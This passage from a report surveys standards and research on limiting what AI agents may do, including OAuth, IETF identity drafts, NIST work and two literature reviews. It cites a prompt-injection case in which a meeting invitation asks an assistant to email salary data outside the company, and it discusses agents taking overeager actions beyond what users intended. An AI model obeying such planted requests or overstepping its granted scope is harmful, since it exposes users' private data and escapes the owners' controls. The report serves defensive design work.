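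The advice also leaves open where each check should run. In one of Surapani and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address. A check at the mail service can examine the recipient, but it has no record that the request came from an invitation. The program that runs the agent can keep that record, but a sub-agent that calls the mail service by another route would bypass a check made there. Owners may therefore need both checks, and they have to make them work together.

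### What standards bodies have settled

By late 2026, published standards covered how a program obtains and uses a token. Standards for identifying agents were still in progress, and none specified what an agent should be allowed to do for a given task.

| Question | Most relevant work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How does a program obtain, exchange and revoke a token? | OAuth 2.0 and its extensions | Published standards |
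| How can a token describe one transaction? | Rich Authorization Requests | Published standard, without a shared vocabulary for tasks |
| How does an agent prove its identity? | WIMSE and AIMS | IETF working-group drafts |
| How do agents communicate across the internet? | Proposed IETF group on agent protocols | Disputed scope in July 2026 |
| What should a particular task allow? | Company policies and research systems | No standard |
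| Where must software check each call? | Company policies and research systems | No standard |

The IETF lists the token procedures described earlier, including exchange and proof of possession, as existing parts of the OAuth framework. OAuth 2.1 gathers current good practice into one document and underlies the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, but it was still a draft in August. These documents let a service enforce a permission once somebody has chosen it.

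*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft on agent identity known as AIMS, describes how to apply existing standards to agents and where gaps remain, without defining a new protocol. It had no working group behind it when Surapani and colleagues surveyed the field on 16 August, but the IETF's WIMSE group, which handles the identity of running software, had adopted it by 9 September. That gives it more standing than individual proposals such as CB4A, but it is still a draft.

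The IETF also considered a new group for communication between agents. In non-binding shows of hands in July, participants favoured forming one by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed initial scope by 124 to 38, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. IETF slides for the proposed group leave identity to WIMSE, authorisation to the OAuth group, and MCP to the Linux Foundation, so the new group would not decide what an agent may do either.

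NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sought comments on a possible project to demonstrate how identity standards apply to agents. NIST said the feedback would help determine the project's "scope, feasibility, and potential value", according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre builds example designs from commercial products (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). A finished example would help a company connect the parts, but the company would still have to choose its agents' permissions.

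The OpenID Foundation's main standard, OpenID Connect, lets a service confirm who a user is. Surapani and colleagues warn against treating that confirmation as permission for an agent's action, because an agent can correctly identify its user and still do more than the user wanted. Rashidi notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its list for applications built on language models. The listing gives developers a reason to look for the risk, but doesn't define how much agency is excessive for a particular assistant.

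Anthropic refers readers to joint government guidance on adopting agentic AI from six agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre with its US and British counterparts. Such guidance advises organisations but doesn't give services a common format to implement. Binding law can also leave the design open. The EU's AI Act calls for systems it classes as high-risk to keep automatic logs and to have people who can intervene and stop them. Surapani and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes these outcomes but not an architecture, and that many agents may fall outside the high-risk class.

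Another open question is whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions. Anthropic suggests that the answer may be a mixture of the two.

### What two reviews found missing

Rashidi found very little evidence to help a company choose between designs. The review covers five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of them compares its design with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark. The papers therefore don't show whether a sandbox or a permission system would stop more of the same attacks, or how many the two would stop together. This is a serious gap in the case for layered defence, because a second layer adds little if it fails in the same situations as the first.

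Researchers also treat related problems separately. Some papers study agents that check a file or web page and then act after it has changed. Others study clients that check a tool server's descriptions once and trust them from then on. Rashidi considers these the same problem, since in both cases the software relies on an old check, but found that neither group of papers cites the other. Checking again just before each use might help with both.

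The access-control papers in the review assume that people write the rules correctly. The study of forbidden-command lists suggests otherwise, and PocketOS's domain token is another example of a person granting more access than they meant to. None of these papers tests its controls on overeager actions. Rashidi suggests replaying recorded overeager actions through existing permission systems to see how many they would block. This experiment would be useful and take little effort.

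Rashidi worked alone and may have missed relevant papers. Eight of the review's 17 categories contain only one paper. The field is also very young, and 17 of the 39 papers date from 2026. Researchers may not have made some of the missing comparisons yet, which would be a less fundamental reason for the lack of a standard than the five premises.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and rated ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements. They gave sandboxes the top rating for enforcing limits while an agent runs, but only for effects on the host machine. They also gave the top rating to capability systems, which include the macaroon tokens described earlier, for ensuring that authority narrows as agents pass it on.

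The mechanisms did worst at limiting accumulated authority. Surapani and colleagues rated whether each kind of mechanism can restrict what an agent learns and does across a whole task, based on what the task needs. Eight of the ten kinds could not do this at all, and the other two, information-flow controls and records of where data came from, could do it only partly. The ratings involve judgement and apply only to the sources the review covered.

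Surapani and colleagues compare the problem to an old one in databases. A company might let staff see salary figures for groups but not for individuals. Someone could then ask for the total salary of a ten-person team and the total for everyone except the manager, both permitted queries, and subtract to find the manager's pay. An agent with access to a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list can make similar inferences, and people often use an agent precisely to combine information from different sources.

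The session labels and budget in Parkinson and colleagues' elastic scheme address part of this gap. But the owner sets the budget per agent, not per task, so an agent could spend the same 600 units summarising one repository's issues as it could on a difficult repair. The labels also don't measure how much the agent has learned, so a session in which it has read one private file has the same "private" label as one in which it has read a thousand.
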